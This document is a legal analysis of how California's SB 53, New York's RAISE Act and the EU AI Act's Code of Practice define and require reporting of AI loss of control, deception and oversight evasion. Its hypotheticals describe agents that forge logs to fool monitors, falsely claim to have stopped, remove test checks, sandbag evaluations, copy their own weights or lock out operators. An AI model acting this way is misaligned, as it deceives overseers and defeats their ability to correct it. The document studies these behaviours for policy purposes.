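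The main document is the frontier AI framework, in which a large developer must explain how it sets thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, applies mitigations, and uses outside assessors. It must also explain how it reviews its assessments before it deploys a model or uses it extensively in-house. The item on thresholds refers to capabilities, and no item refers to propensities as such. The closest is the item on internal use, which covers the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms". This is a behaviour, but a developer has to address it only as a source of catastrophic risk.

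A large developer must publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model, including its risk summaries and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A smaller frontier developer's report needs only basic facts, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses.

A developer in California can choose any reasonable schedule for its regular summaries on internal use, while in New York the office that administers the Act has to agree to the schedule. Both laws require a summary of "any assessment", so a developer that has carried out no assessment has nothing to summarise. It would still have to explain in its framework how it assesses such risks, and then follow that framework.

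The ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk does not apply to statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. The ban covers developers of every size, but the penalty clauses in both states apply only to large developers.

These duties leave the first judgement to the developer. If a company finds that its coding agent removes the checks from software tests, its staff must judge whether this could foreseeably lead to a single incident above the threshold. If they reasonably conclude that it could not, the company can leave the behaviour out of its summaries without misleading anyone about catastrophic risk. If they conclude that it could, the company must disclose the assessment but may still release the model, unless its own framework commits it to withhold it.

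An employee might disagree with that judgement, and California protects safety staff who report a danger. For these protections, the definition of catastrophic risk refers to a "foundation model" instead of a "frontier model", so a frontier developer's employee can also report dangers from a smaller model. New York has no equivalent because, according to MultiState, its legislature removed the whistleblower provisions from the RAISE Act before passing it.

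Illinois changed the duties more than the definition. From 2028, a large developer there must pay for an annual independent audit of its compliance with the framework and transparency requirements. An auditor could find that a company had failed to assess a risk that its framework covers. But because the framework deals with catastrophic risk, it may not cover a model tendency that causes only small incidents.

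### Reviewing the definition

California's yearly review under section 22757.14 of SB 53 covers only the definitions that determine who and what the state regulates. The Department of Technology therefore has no mandate to propose changing the harm threshold or covering another kind of conduct.

The Assembly Committee's explanation of the review also concerns scope. The committee noted that more efficient training may reduce the compute needed to build a dangerous model, and that the department could recommend criteria based on capabilities instead of compute. It did not discuss what would happen if the harms differed from what the legislature expected. If most serious losses came from patterns like the 30 thefts, the section would not assign anyone to propose a change.

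The other two states have wider reviews. New York's office must publish a yearly report from 2028 with any recommended updates, which can address any part of the article, and the Illinois agency must do the same for its Act from 2029. Either could recommend aggregating linked incidents, for instance, but the legislature would have to pass the change.

### Objections to the threshold

Critics of these bills have often focused on which companies they cover. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he wrote that a law limited to the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. In New York, opponents of the RAISE Act worried about the burden on the state's startups. *RTFB the RAISE Act*, a forum post in favour of the bill, replied that none of the 9,000 startups in question would have had to do anything. IAPP's *NY sends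 AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk* quotes a defender of the bill as saying that it holds the large companies to even less than they promised.

The most obvious objection to the threshold of harm is that it is too high. An incident that kills 45 people is a disaster by any normal standard, and most safety regulators would act before the death toll reached 51. Part of the answer is that SB 53 adds to other laws rather than replacing them, so victims can still sue, and prosecutors can still bring charges where a person has committed a crime. The legislature also wanted a narrow law about dangers that earlier technology did not pose, and a threshold keeps developers and officials from spending their time on minor faults.

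The definition of catastrophic risk covers possible harm, so a small incident can be evidence of a large risk. If an agent releases a worm that damages three hospitals before engineers stop it, the developer has good reason to ask what would have happened if it had reached 300. This reasoning works well for pathogens and computer worms, where the harm can spread, but not for a payments agent that can reach at most $40 million at a time. That agent could steal every week for years without posing a catastrophic risk, unless its thefts were linked.

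Even if separate harms could be added up, the list of conduct would exclude ordinary errors and bad advice, which are not theft or extortion however many people they affect. This answers most of the objection that defenders of the single-incident rule could raise, that adding up harms would be unmanageable because every popular product would look catastrophic. A model with 100 million users would pass $1 billion by costing each of them a little over $10. The phrase that California removed, "scheme, or course of conduct", would have been a reasonable compromise because it would have made it easier to add up coordinated thefts without including every unrelated loss.

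Developers also complain that "foreseeable and material" gives them too little guidance. The exception for reasonable statements made in good faith partly addresses this, and a company that documents its reasoning should face little legal risk from an honest mistake. However, the same exception makes it harder for the Attorney General to challenge a company that sets a conveniently high threshold for "material".

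For someone concerned about misalignment, the main problem with the threshold is that it measures the scale of possible harm rather than misalignment itself. A developer would want to know that its model deceives it even if it could not estimate how many people the model could injure. Deaths and dollar losses are easier to establish than misalignment after a disaster, when investigators can count them, but a developer has to forecast them beforehand. It is hard to see how anyone could tell whether an agent's next failure would injure 40 people or 60. The developer could, however, measure now how often the agent deceives its supervisors in testing.

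## Evading control, loss of control and deception in the state laws

Four provisions of SB 53 come closest to covering misalignment. Two are in the definition of catastrophic risk, whose list of conduct includes evading control and committing certain crimes without human oversight. The third is the definition of a critical safety incident, which includes loss of control and some deception of the developer. The fourth requires large developers to plan for models that get around oversight inside the company. The amended RAISE Act repeats all four almost word for word.

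### Evading control

The evasion clause in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) reads "Evading the control of its frontier developer or user." The statute does not define "evading", "control" or "user".

"Control" could mean the power to stop and correct a model, or the power to decide what the model does on each occasion. On the second reading, a coding agent evades control whenever it ignores an instruction, even if the programmer can switch it off a moment later. The first reading is closer to how people normally talk about losing control of a machine, and it still covers some deadly mistakes that the listed crimes leave out. Hospital software that misjudges a dose probably hasn't evaded control by that mistake alone, but it probably has if it also works around nurses who try to override it.

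"Evading" suggests avoiding something by stealth or cunning. A driver who openly refuses a police officer's order is defying the officer rather than evading him. A program that has frozen and no longer responds to its stop button is doing neither. The word therefore seems to require a purpose, or at least behaviour that looks purposeful.

A model can evade its user's control while doing what its developer trained it to do. In a hypothetical case, a power company uses an agent to switch circuits on its grid. The developer has trained the agent to finish any switching sequence it starts, by whatever means necessary, because a half-finished sequence can damage equipment. During a storm, the company's operator orders the agent to stop. The agent replies that it has stopped but carries on, causing a blackout in which 60 people die.

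The clause is better read as covering a model that evades the control of either its developer or its user. California's legislature told courts to construe the law liberally, and the user is often the only person who can stop a model in time. A developer might argue that the clause applies only when neither has control, just as a car "beyond the control of its owner or driver" is one that nobody is steering. On that reading, a developer could avoid the clause by training its model to ignore its users.

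"Evading" would fit less well if the agent had openly told the operator that it would not stop until the sequence was complete. But the operator would have had no more control over the grid, and the same people might have died. The clause would be clearer if it covered a model that resists or escapes control.

The clause names both the developer and the user, which avoids the question of whose intent matters but causes a different problem when the two disagree. Suppose a user persuades a model to ignore its safety rules and help poison a reservoir. The Attorney General could argue that the model evaded its developer's control, because it escaped a restriction the developer tried to impose, even though it obeyed its user. But the user did most of the evading, and most people would call this misuse. It is also unclear who counts as the user when a customer uses a chatbot that a bank built on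 someone else's model.

The July 2025 draft of SB 53 treated evasion as a "dangerous capability", meaning something a model had the capacity to do. In September, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection still described all the listed conduct as capabilities that used to require "expert-level knowledge". Focusing on capability makes sense for building a weapon, but not for a model evading its developer. A model that could evade its monitors but never tries may be safer than a less capable one that tries at every opportunity. The enacted text refers to a model "doing" one of the listed things, so a developer assessing whether evasion is a foreseeable risk has to consider its model's propensities as well as its capabilities.

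### Crimes without human oversight

The clause on unsupervised conduct covers cyberattacks, and also conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft "if the conduct had been committed by a human". Intent still matters under this comparison, because these crimes depend partly on what the person was thinking. Taking someone's money is generally theft only if the taker means to deprive the owner of it, and theft by false pretense requires a lie, not just a false statement.

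Suppose an agent that runs a company's accounts sends $1.2 billion to the wrong bank. It might have misread an account number, or it might have moved the money because the auditors were about to close its project, and written a fake invoice to cover the transfer. The payment is the same in both cases, but a human clerk who misread the number would not have committed theft. The court therefore has to decide what the imaginary human knew and wanted.

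The most workable approach is probably to infer a purpose from the surrounding conduct, as courts do with people. The fake invoice is good evidence of a plan, whoever wrote it. But investigators may have to rely on the model's own account of its reasons, which could be incomplete or false. Looking only at the outward act and assuming that the human meant to do it would make every large mistaken payment theft. Requiring proof that the model itself had a guilty mind would demand evidence that nobody could supply.

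"Cyberattack" raises a similar question, although the clause does not compare it with a human crime. SB 53 does not define the term. An agent that retries a failed request a million times can bring down a hospital's website as a deliberate attack would, but a court might hesitate to call an accidental overload an attack.

The clause also requires that the conduct take place with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". A clerk who approves 400 actions an hour without reading them is probably not providing meaningful oversight. The case of a careful supervisor who reads every report while the agent falsifies them is harder, and more important for misalignment. The developer could argue that she was supervising the agent. The Attorney General could answer that her supervision was not meaningful because the reports were false. The second argument is more persuasive, because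 under the first, the models best at deceiving their supervisors would be the least likely to meet the definition.

New York's original bill, printed by the New York State Senate, named mental states such as recklessness without explaining how a model could have them. It also covered "the solicitation or aiding and abetting" of a crime, which would clearly include an agent that pays a stranger to sabotage a water plant. The list in the enacted law does not mention solicitation. A court could still apply the law to some of these cases, because someone who hires a killer can be guilty of murder.

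### Four kinds of critical safety incident

The definition of catastrophic risk looks ahead to what might happen. Section 22757.11(d) defines the events that a developer must report once they have happened:

- someone or something gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, modifies them or copies them out of the developer's systems, and this "results in death or bodily injury";
- there is "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk";
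- there is "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury"; or
- a model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring" of that developer, subject to two further conditions.

The item on weights does not specify who must do the copying, so although it seems aimed at thieves, it could also apply to a model that copies its own weights to an outside server. Under the July draft, which the Assembly Committee summarised, the developer would have had to report this even if no harm followed. Under the enacted law, this item covers the copying only once someone dies or is injured.

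The definition of catastrophic risk covers only foreseeable risks, so after a disaster a developer might argue that nobody could have foreseen it and that the item on catastrophic risk does not apply. The argument would look bad in public, and a court might reject it, but the wording allows it. The items on weights and loss of control do not require foreseeability.

### Loss of control

SB 53 does not define loss of control. The Assembly Committee came closest to explaining it, describing scenarios where models "operate in harmful ways without the direct control of a human overseer". This description is too broad in one respect. A company that leaves an agent to run unattended for a month does not have direct control of it, but the company has not lost control as long as someone can still log in and stop the agent.

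The requirement of death or injury produces odd results. If a frontier model operating a warehouse robot ignores the stop command and breaks a worker's wrist, the developer probably has to report it, because one bodily injury is enough. But if a model copies itself to servers that its developer cannot reach and runs there for six months without hurting anyone, this item does not require a report, even though the developer has completely lost control of the model.

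Property damage alone does not make a loss of control reportable. An agent that manages the cooling in a data centre might lock out its operators and ruin $900 million of equipment without injuring anyone. This would not be a reportable loss of control, and the damage would be too small for the item on catastrophic risk. The developer would have to report the incident only if the agent had also deceived the developer in the way the last item describes.

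The Future of Privacy Forum's guide lists loss of control that "results in injury or major property damage" among the incidents covered, but the statute requires death or bodily injury. The discrepancy may come from the July draft, which included damage to "rights in money or property". The post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* correctly notes that later amendments added the injury condition. A compliance officer relying on the guide would report a loss of control that ruined a data centre but injured no one, which the statute doesn't require.

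It is also unclear how far "control" extends. A chatbot might tell a diabetic to stop taking insulin, even though its developer trained it never to do so, and the diabetic might die as a result. The developer would still have control in the narrow sense, because it could correct the chatbot or switch it off. On a broader reading, it would have lost control over what the chatbot told its users. That reading would turn this item into a general duty to report fatal malfunctions, which seems more than the legislature intended for a law about frontier risks.

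### Deceiving the developer

Only the item on deception requires no harm. The model must deceive its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside any test meant to provoke such deception, and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

In a hypothetical case, a model works as a research agent inside the company that built it, while a monitoring program logs its activity. The agent begins probing the control systems of a power grid and forges the logs so that the developer won't notice. An engineer discovers the forgery before the agent does any damage. This incident probably meets every condition, so the developer would have to report it. Changing one fact at a time shows how much each condition affects the duty to report.

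If a bank uses the same model and the agent forges only the bank's logs, the agent is deceiving a user rather than the developer, so this item does not apply. It might apply if the developer relies on those logs to monitor its model. Many companies run agents on their own systems with their own monitoring, so the item leaves out much of the deception that matters to the people using the model.

An agent that tells its developer it has run an experiment when it hasn't is lying, but probably not for the purpose of subverting controls or monitoring. The coding agent that removes the checks from software tests is a closer case. Ordinary software tests check the program, so they are not obviously controls on the agent, but a developer that relies on them to catch sabotage by its agents would have more reason to treat them as controls.

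A developer need not report behaviour that a test was designed to elicit. Suppose the developer stages a test in which the agent finds an unlocked switch for its monitor and has a reason to turn it off. If the agent does so and lies about it, the developer need not report this. But if the developer is testing only how well the agent can hack, and the agent forges its logs on its own initiative, the exclusion does not apply, because the test was not designed to elicit the forgery.

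A model could also deliberately do badly on a test of its weapons knowledge so that its developer considers it safe to release. The exclusion would not apply to a test designed only to measure knowledge, but the developer might still deny that such a test counts as "controls or monitoring". Treating these tests as part of monitoring the model seems reasonable, since developers use them to decide what safeguards it needs.

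If the agent forges its logs only to hide that it skipped a slow step in a routine task, all the conditions other than increased risk are met. The developer would probably conclude that it had nothing to report because the incident did not show a materially increased risk of mass casualties. Someone studying misalignment might still find the incident alarming, because an agent that forges logs over something trivial may also do so when the stakes are higher.

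The word "demonstrates" helps a little here, because it makes the condition depend on what the incident reveals. Davis Polk (2026), a law firm, omits the word when it summarises the same condition in New York as deception that "materially increases catastrophic risks". An agent that turns off a monitor for ten minutes in an empty building may not make a catastrophe any more likely during that time, but the incident may show that the danger was greater than the developer had thought. That should satisfy the enacted wording. However, the law does not specify what to compare the risk with, so a developer that already rated its model as very dangerous could claim that the incident revealed nothing new.

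The July draft had the exclusion for evaluations but not the condition about risk, so a developer would have had to report an agent that forged its logs to hide a skipped step. The legislature may have added the condition to spare officials a stream of minor reports, which is a fair concern if a company runs thousands of agents. But the condition requires the developer to make a difficult judgement about its own product, and the developer has an obvious interest in the answer.

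The exclusion for evaluations is easier to defend. Without it, the companies that tested hardest for deception would have the most to report, and they might respond by testing less. But the exclusion also exempts deception found in staged tests from reporting, and these tests are one of the most likely places for a developer to discover deception before it causes harm. Some of that evidence still reaches the public or the state if the developer includes it in an assessment of catastrophic risk, but in the developer's own summary.

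The Future of Privacy Forum summarizes this item as "a model deliberately evading developer safeguards". The summary omits the exclusion for evaluations and the condition about risk. It also adds "deliberately", a word the statute does not use, although a model that deceives *to* subvert its monitoring presumably does so for a purpose.

### Circumventing oversight inside the company

A model can be dangerous before its developer releases it, particularly if the developer uses it to write code or run experiments. SB 53 therefore requires a large developer's frontier AI framework to cover catastrophic risk from internal use, including "risks resulting from a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms" (item 10 in AGORA's copy).

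The framework requirement is wider than the item on deception in that it also covers models that circumvent oversight without deceiving anyone. Suppose a research agent finds that a monitoring program slows it down, so it moves its work to a machine without one and records the reason in its notes. The agent has deceived nobody and the move has caused no harm, so the developer has no incident to report. But the agent has circumvented an oversight mechanism, and a large developer must explain in its framework how it assesses and manages the catastrophic risk from such behaviour.

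The clause doesn't make the circumvention itself unlawful. The Attorney General could sue only if the company broke its own framework, which would be hard to prove if the framework contained just a vague promise to monitor internal use. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) asks for slightly more than California's law, since it requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each item rather than how it "approaches" it. That might help New York's officials reject a framework that lacks specifics.

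A smaller frontier developer is not required to have a framework, so it would have no duty under this clause even if it relied heavily on its own agents. The clause also does not cover agents that evade a customer's oversight, because that is not internal use. If the research agent moved its work to an unmonitored machine at a bank, this clause would not require the developer to consider it, though the developer might have to do so elsewhere in its assessment of catastrophic risk.

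The July draft would have required large developers to publish their assessments of risk from internal use, subject to redactions, instead of only sending the state a summary. The Assembly Committee observed in September that the most serious risks "may emerge well before deployment", while transparency reports cover only released models. The public may therefore learn least about unreleased models, which their developers are still trying to understand.

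### New York's original "safety incident"

The RAISE Act, as first passed, defined the incidents developers must report more broadly. In the New York State Senate's text, a "safety incident" included a frontier model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user". It also included "escape of the model weights", unauthorized use of a model, and "the critical failure of any technical or administrative controls". If no critical harm had occurred, each of these counted only if it provided "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm".

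The amended Act replaced this with California's four items. The item closest to the earlier phrase about unrequested behaviour covers a model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer". The new wording therefore does not cover an agent that openly does something dangerous that nobody asked for, unless the agent causes a kind of harm that another item covers.

The table applies the three definitions to five events in which nobody dies or is injured. The entries are readings of the text, because no court has interpreted these definitions.

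| Event | SB 53, July 2025 draft | RAISE Act, as first passed | Enacted SB 53 and amended RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model copies its own weights to an outside server, without deceiving anyone | Reportable | Reportable if it shows increased risk | Not reportable |
| A model locks out its operators and ruins $900 million of equipment, without deceiving anyone | Reportable | Reportable if it shows increased risk | Not reportable |
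| An agent forges its developer's logs to hide a skipped step in routine work | Reportable | Reportable if it shows increased risk | Probably not reportable |
| An agent openly rents extra servers that nobody asked for | Not reportable | Reportable if it shows increased risk | Not reportable |
| A model disables its monitor and lies about it, in a test designed to see whether it would | Not reportable | Possibly reportable | Not reportable |

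Like SB 1047, the original New York bill came close to the ordinary idea of misalignment because its test was whether the model did something its user had not requested. It did not exclude evaluations, so a developer might have had to report its own staged tests if they revealed a serious enough risk.

The condition about increased risk in New York's original law would have filtered out most trivial cases. An agent that reformatted a spreadsheet without asking would not have counted as an incident, but one that rented servers to keep itself running might have. California's phrase "materially increased catastrophic risk" serves much the same purpose. New York could therefore have kept the broader list of behaviour without overwhelming its officials with reports. One advantage of the change is that every frontier developer must now report incidents, whereas the original duty applied only to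 large developers.

### Reporting periods and confidentiality

In California, a developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it. New York allows 72 hours from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough "to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. Both states also have a 24-hour rule for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury. According to the Assembly Committee, a developer that has alerted the police under California's rule must still file the ordinary report afterwards.

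Suppose engineers at a company covered by both laws notice forged logs on Monday, 1 March 2027. At noon on Tuesday, they have enough evidence for a reasonable belief that the forgery is a critical safety incident, and they confirm it the following Monday, 8 March. The company must report the incident to New York by noon on Friday, 5 March. Its California deadline is 17 March if it "discovered" the incident on that Tuesday, or 23 March if it discovered it only on confirmation. SB 53 does not define discovery, so a company that investigates slowly might get more time to report.

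The summaries differ on these points too. In the same analysis, the Assembly Committee counted California's 15-day limit from the incident in one place and, correctly, from its discovery in another. For deception, the two dates could be months apart, since a model that hides its actions well may delay discovery. Davis Polk describes New York's 72-hour reporting duty as applying to large developers, but the Act imposes it on every frontier developer. In both states, only large developers face a penalty for failing to report.

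A developer's report must give the date of the incident, explain why it qualifies, describe it in "a short and plain statement", and say whether it involved internal use. Members of the public can also report incidents, and Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* web page links to a confidential portal for both groups. The state must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review the public's. Someone outside the company will rarely know that a model has deceived its developer, so the state depends heavily on the developer to report it.

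California's protections for safety staff are a partial check, because they cover an employee who tells the Attorney General that her company has failed to file a required report. But the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that companies do not have to tell the Office about a specific and substantial danger. A developer might therefore know that its model is likely to deceive it in a dangerous way, but have no incident to report until the model does so outside a test.

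Both states exempt incident reports and summaries of internal risk from their public-records laws, though officials can share them within government. California permits its Office and Attorney General to send incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or state agencies after strongly considering risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and security more generally. The reports may contain details that would help someone attack a model, which is a good reason to keep parts of them confidential but a weaker reason to exempt the whole report.

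The Institute for Law & AI also finds it unclear what will follow from these reports. Neither statute requires a developer to withdraw the model or correct the fault after filing a report, although the developer must follow any response it has promised in its framework. New York's office can fill some of this gap by making rules under a provision that specifically mentions "post-critical safety incident information".

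Starting on 1 January 2027, California's Office must send the legislature and the governor a yearly report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents it has reviewed. The Assembly Committee expected the Office to publish the report too. New York's equivalent starts a year later. Anonymity may be hard to preserve because there are only a few frontier developers. If only one company reports that a model deceived it, the Office may have to leave out how the model did it, which is what other developers would most need to know.

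## Loss of control and misalignment in the European texts

The AI Act regulates the most capable models through the term "systemic risk". The term's definition does not mention alignment, but a recital and the Code of Practice do.

### Systemic risk in Article 3(65)

Article 3(65) of the Act, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model's developer through the companies that build on it to their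 customers.

The payments model discussed earlier, which stole $40 million from each of 30 companies, would probably not pose a catastrophic risk in California because no single theft was large enough. It might well pose a systemic risk in Europe, because the Act has no single-incident rule or minimum loss. A fault that one developer passes on to 30 customers is also a good example of harm spreading along the value chain. The Commission would still have to show that the impact on the EU market was significant.

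The requirement that the risk be "specific" to high-impact capabilities is harder to apply to misalignment. Weak models also delete the checks from software tests and lie about it, so a developer could argue that this behaviour does not depend on advanced capabilities. But Article 3(2) defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and capability can change both. If two agents have the same tendency to divert money, the weaker one may get caught at the first forged invoice, while the stronger one may go unnoticed for a year and so pose a risk that the weaker one does not.

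### From Recital 110 to the Code

The European Commission's *Recital 110* gives examples of systemic risk. According to the recital, "international approaches" have identified a need to watch for intentional misuse and for "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", the phrase from the Bletchley Declaration. The EU's legislators were therefore reporting a concern other bodies had raised, and they did not set a test for alignment. They mentioned human intent but not human values. They listed models that copy themselves or train other models separately, although a misaligned model might do either.

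The Code's Safety and Security chapter builds on this recital. The European Commission published the final version on 10 July 2025, and the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reprints the text with a statement by the experts who chaired the drafting. Appendix 1.4 lists four "specified systemic risks": weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A signatory must assess all four for each model the chapter covers, even if it considers one far-fetched.

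### What counts as loss of control

Appendix 1.4 defines loss of control as risks from humans "losing the ability to reliably direct ...". Because of the word "or", losing any one of these abilities is enough. The definition would cover an agent that operators can switch off but cannot retrain, as well as one that accepts new instructions but restarts itself whenever someone stops it.

The definition refers to "humans" without specifying which ones. If a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer modify or shut down copies that other people run. Those people can still switch off their own copies, so humans in general have not lost control. The grid agent from the previous section, which ignored the operator's order to stop, is a harder case. Its developer might have been able to disable it within a few hours, but the blackout began in minutes. The word "reliably" helps the definition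 cover this case, because an ability that nobody can use in time is not reliable.

The meaning of "reliably direct" is less clear for ordinary misbehaviour. Suppose an agent removes the checks from software tests in one run out of twenty. A programmer who can restore the tests and stop the agent is probably still in control of it under the Code, as she would be in everyday speech. On a literal reading she has already lost control, because the agent doesn't follow directions reliably, but that reading would make nearly every flawed model a case of loss of control. It also fits poorly with the next sentence of the definition, which lists "misalignment with human intent or values" among the things from which loss of control "may emerge". Listing misalignment as a cause would make little sense if it were itself loss of control.

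The other listed causes are self-reasoning, self-replication, self-improvement, deception, resistance to goal modification, power-seeking, and creating or improving AI systems autonomously. Several of these can occur in a well-aligned model. For example, a developer might ask a model to improve its own code, and the model might do so too quickly for anyone to follow the changes.

Unlike the state laws, the definition sets no minimum number of deaths or dollar amount of damage. But one of the chapter's recitals directs signatories to resolve doubts about the appendix by considering the probability and severity of harm, so the drafters did not have in mind a toy robot that ignores its off switch. A signatory must still include loss of control in its assessment even if it estimates that an escaped model would injure only 40 people.

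### Misalignment among the propensities

Appendix 1.3 lists potential sources of systemic risk and separates what a model can do from what it tends to do. "Capabilities to evade human oversight" and to self-replicate are in the list of capabilities. The list of propensities has ten entries:

- misalignment with human intent;
- misalignment with human values;
- a tendency to use capabilities in harmful ways, such as to manipulate or deceive;
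- a tendency to "hallucinate", misinform or obscure sources;
- discriminatory bias;
- unreliable performance;
- lawlessness;
- "goal-pursuing", harmful resistance to goal modification, or "power-seeking";
- "colluding" with other AI models or systems; and
- failing to coordinate with them, or coming into conflict with them.

The entry on lawlessness is more useful than its name suggests. It covers acting without reasonable regard to the legal duties that a person in a similar position would have, or to the legally protected interests of the people affected. This comparison with a human extends to carelessness, whereas SB 53's covers only four crimes. A pharmacist who made the same mistake as the unsupervised dosing software discussed earlier would probably breach a duty of care. The entry can also be applied without deciding whose intent the model should follow, because the law already determines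 what a pharmacist owes to a patient.

The entries overlap a good deal. A model that invents a source when its developer wants it to be honest is hallucinating, performing unreliably and departing from human intent. This overlap causes few practical problems, because the list is meant to remind signatories what to look for, and no duty depends on which entry a behaviour falls under. A lawyer might still object that such a list defines nothing, and it would need much tighter drafting if it prohibited these propensities.

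### Deception

The chapter's glossary defines deception as "model behaviours that systematically produce false beliefs in others", including behaviour in pursuit of goals that involve evading oversight. Its example is a model that detects that it is being evaluated and deliberately underperforms.

This definition differs from the deception item in SB 53 in two ways. The "others" can be anybody, so an agent that forges a bank's logs is deceiving someone even if its developer knows the truth. The definition also doesn't require the model to have a purpose. Read literally, it means that a chatbot deceives people if it gives thousands of them the same wrong advice about a medicine, because it systematically produces false beliefs, although most people would call this an error.

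The word "systematically" seems to exclude a single lie, which would be a serious omission if the lie concealed an escape. The glossary reduces this problem by defining "including" to mean that the examples that follow are the minimum a term must cover. Behaviour aimed at evading oversight should therefore count as deception even if investigators have found only one instance.

But deception has less legal effect in the Code than in SB 53, which makes some deception a reportable incident. The Code treats deception as a possible cause of loss of control, a means of harmful manipulation, and something evaluators must guard against. A signatory that catches its model lying has to take this into account, but it does not have to report the lie as a serious incident unless something worse follows.

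### One model through the process

Suppose a developer wants to sell a model that companies will use to manage their servers. During training, its engineers notice that when they tell the model to retire the server it runs on, it occasionally starts a copy of itself on another machine first, without being asked. The developer has signed the chapter, so it must complete a full risk assessment before it places the model on the market.

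**Identification and scenarios.** Loss of control is already on the list of risks. The developer must write scenarios of how it might happen with this particular model. For example, the agent might hide a copy of itself on a customer's forgotten backup server, keep changing settings there, and start a new copy whenever an administrator deletes the old one. The developer must also gather information that does not depend on the model, for example from research papers and incident databases.

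**Evaluation.** The developer then has to test the model's capabilities, propensities and "affordances", such as access to tools and computing power. This must include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. The Code suggests methods such as red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, and "model organisms", which are models that researchers train to have a flaw so that they can study it.

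The tests need enough runs to detect a rare tendency. If the agent hides a copy in one run out of 200, and the runs are independent, then

chance of missing it in 100 runs = 0.995^100 ≈ 61%

chance of missing it in 600 runs = 0.995^600 ≈ 5%

The glossary mentions "large enough sample sizes" as one sign of a valid evaluation but gives no figure. Appendix 3.4, however, states that evaluation teams should normally have at least 20 business days.

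Appendix 3.2 covers two ways a test can understate the danger. "Under-elicitation" means that the evaluators did not get the model to do its best, perhaps because they gave it too little time or the wrong tools. "Sandbagging" means that the model did badly on purpose. Signatories must use state-of-the-art techniques to minimise both. They must try at least as hard as likely misusers would to draw out the model's abilities, and they must test it under the conditions in which customers will use it. For the server agent, this means testing it with the administrator's permissions it will have at a real company.

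Elicitation works better for capabilities than for propensities. If evaluators train and prompt the agent until it hides a copy, they show that it can do so, but not how often it would at an ordinary company. More prompting may also fail to reveal a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test. The glossary calls for evaluations that are valid outside the test environment, so the developer should make its test servers hard to distinguish from real ones.

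The developer must also appoint independent external evaluators, unless it has searched for qualified ones and found none, or the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already passed. This second exception is weak on misalignment. The new model must score no higher than the old one on capability benchmarks, but its propensities must only have no *known* difference that would materially increase the risk. A developer that changed how it trained its agent, and did not check whether the agent had started hiding copies of itself, might therefore avoid an outside evaluation that would have revealed this.

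To decide whether to proceed, the developer estimates the probability and severity of harm, in numbers or in words such as "unlikely" and "high", and compares the result with risk tiers it set in advance. For the four specified risks, it must define these tiers "in terms of model capabilities" and may add propensities. For loss of control, this priority seems reversed. Two server agents might be equally good at copying themselves, but only one might ever do it unasked. A developer that used capabilities alone would place both in the same tier.

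One reason for the rule is that capabilities are easier to measure than tendencies, and a model that cannot copy itself is safe in this respect whatever its tendencies. The developer must also consider all the evidence it has gathered and leave a safety margin for errors in testing, so it could hardly ignore the hidden copies. But the Code does not require it to set a limit in advance on how often they may occur.

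If the developer concludes that the risk is not acceptable, it must not proceed until it has reduced the risk. It may have to withhold, restrict or recall the model. This rule applies to developing the model and using it internally as well as to selling it. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act impose no such rule unless the developer has written one into its own framework.

**Mitigation.** The developer might filter its training data, monitor the agent's actions, or give access to a few trusted customers first. The chapter treats models as possible "insider threats", alongside disgruntled employees and spies, and requires sandboxes (isolated environments for running the agent) to reduce the risk that it copies its own weights out. The developer must then test whether these measures work, including against attempts to defeat them.

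A developer could train the agent not to hide copies, but this could also teach the agent to hide them better. The Code gives the example of training on instances of bad behaviour, which can make later instances harder to identify. A developer that uses this method must describe such limitations to the regulator.

**The Model Report.** The developer must normally give the AI Office, the Commission's department for AI, a report on all of this by the time it places the model on the market. The report contains the evaluation results, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the developer's reasons for considering the risk acceptable. The AI Office can allow a delay of up to 15 business days if the developer is acting in good faith and supplies an interim report. If the model is among its most capable, the developer must generally update the report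 every six months, and sooner if the model's propensities change materially. The public gets at most a summary, and only as far as publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

The Model Report must also specify which principles the developer intends the model to follow, how the model should prioritise conflicting instructions, and what it should refuse to do. This partly answers the question of whose intent matters. If the developer has specified that the agent must never start a copy of itself without permission, the engineers' observation shows a departure from that stated intent, and the AI Office can compare the observation with the specification. However, the specification may not reflect what customers want, and a developer could make its model look better aligned by writing a vaguer specification.

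### Serious incidents

A signatory must also report serious incidents to the AI Office, and to national authorities where applicable. The deadline for the initial report depends on what the model's involvement led to, directly or indirectly:

| Outcome | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model's exfiltration of its own weights | 5 days |
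| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

The reporting period starts when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. The developer must report even if it only suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that the model caused the outcome. The root-cause analysis can come later. The developer must send updates on an unresolved case at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

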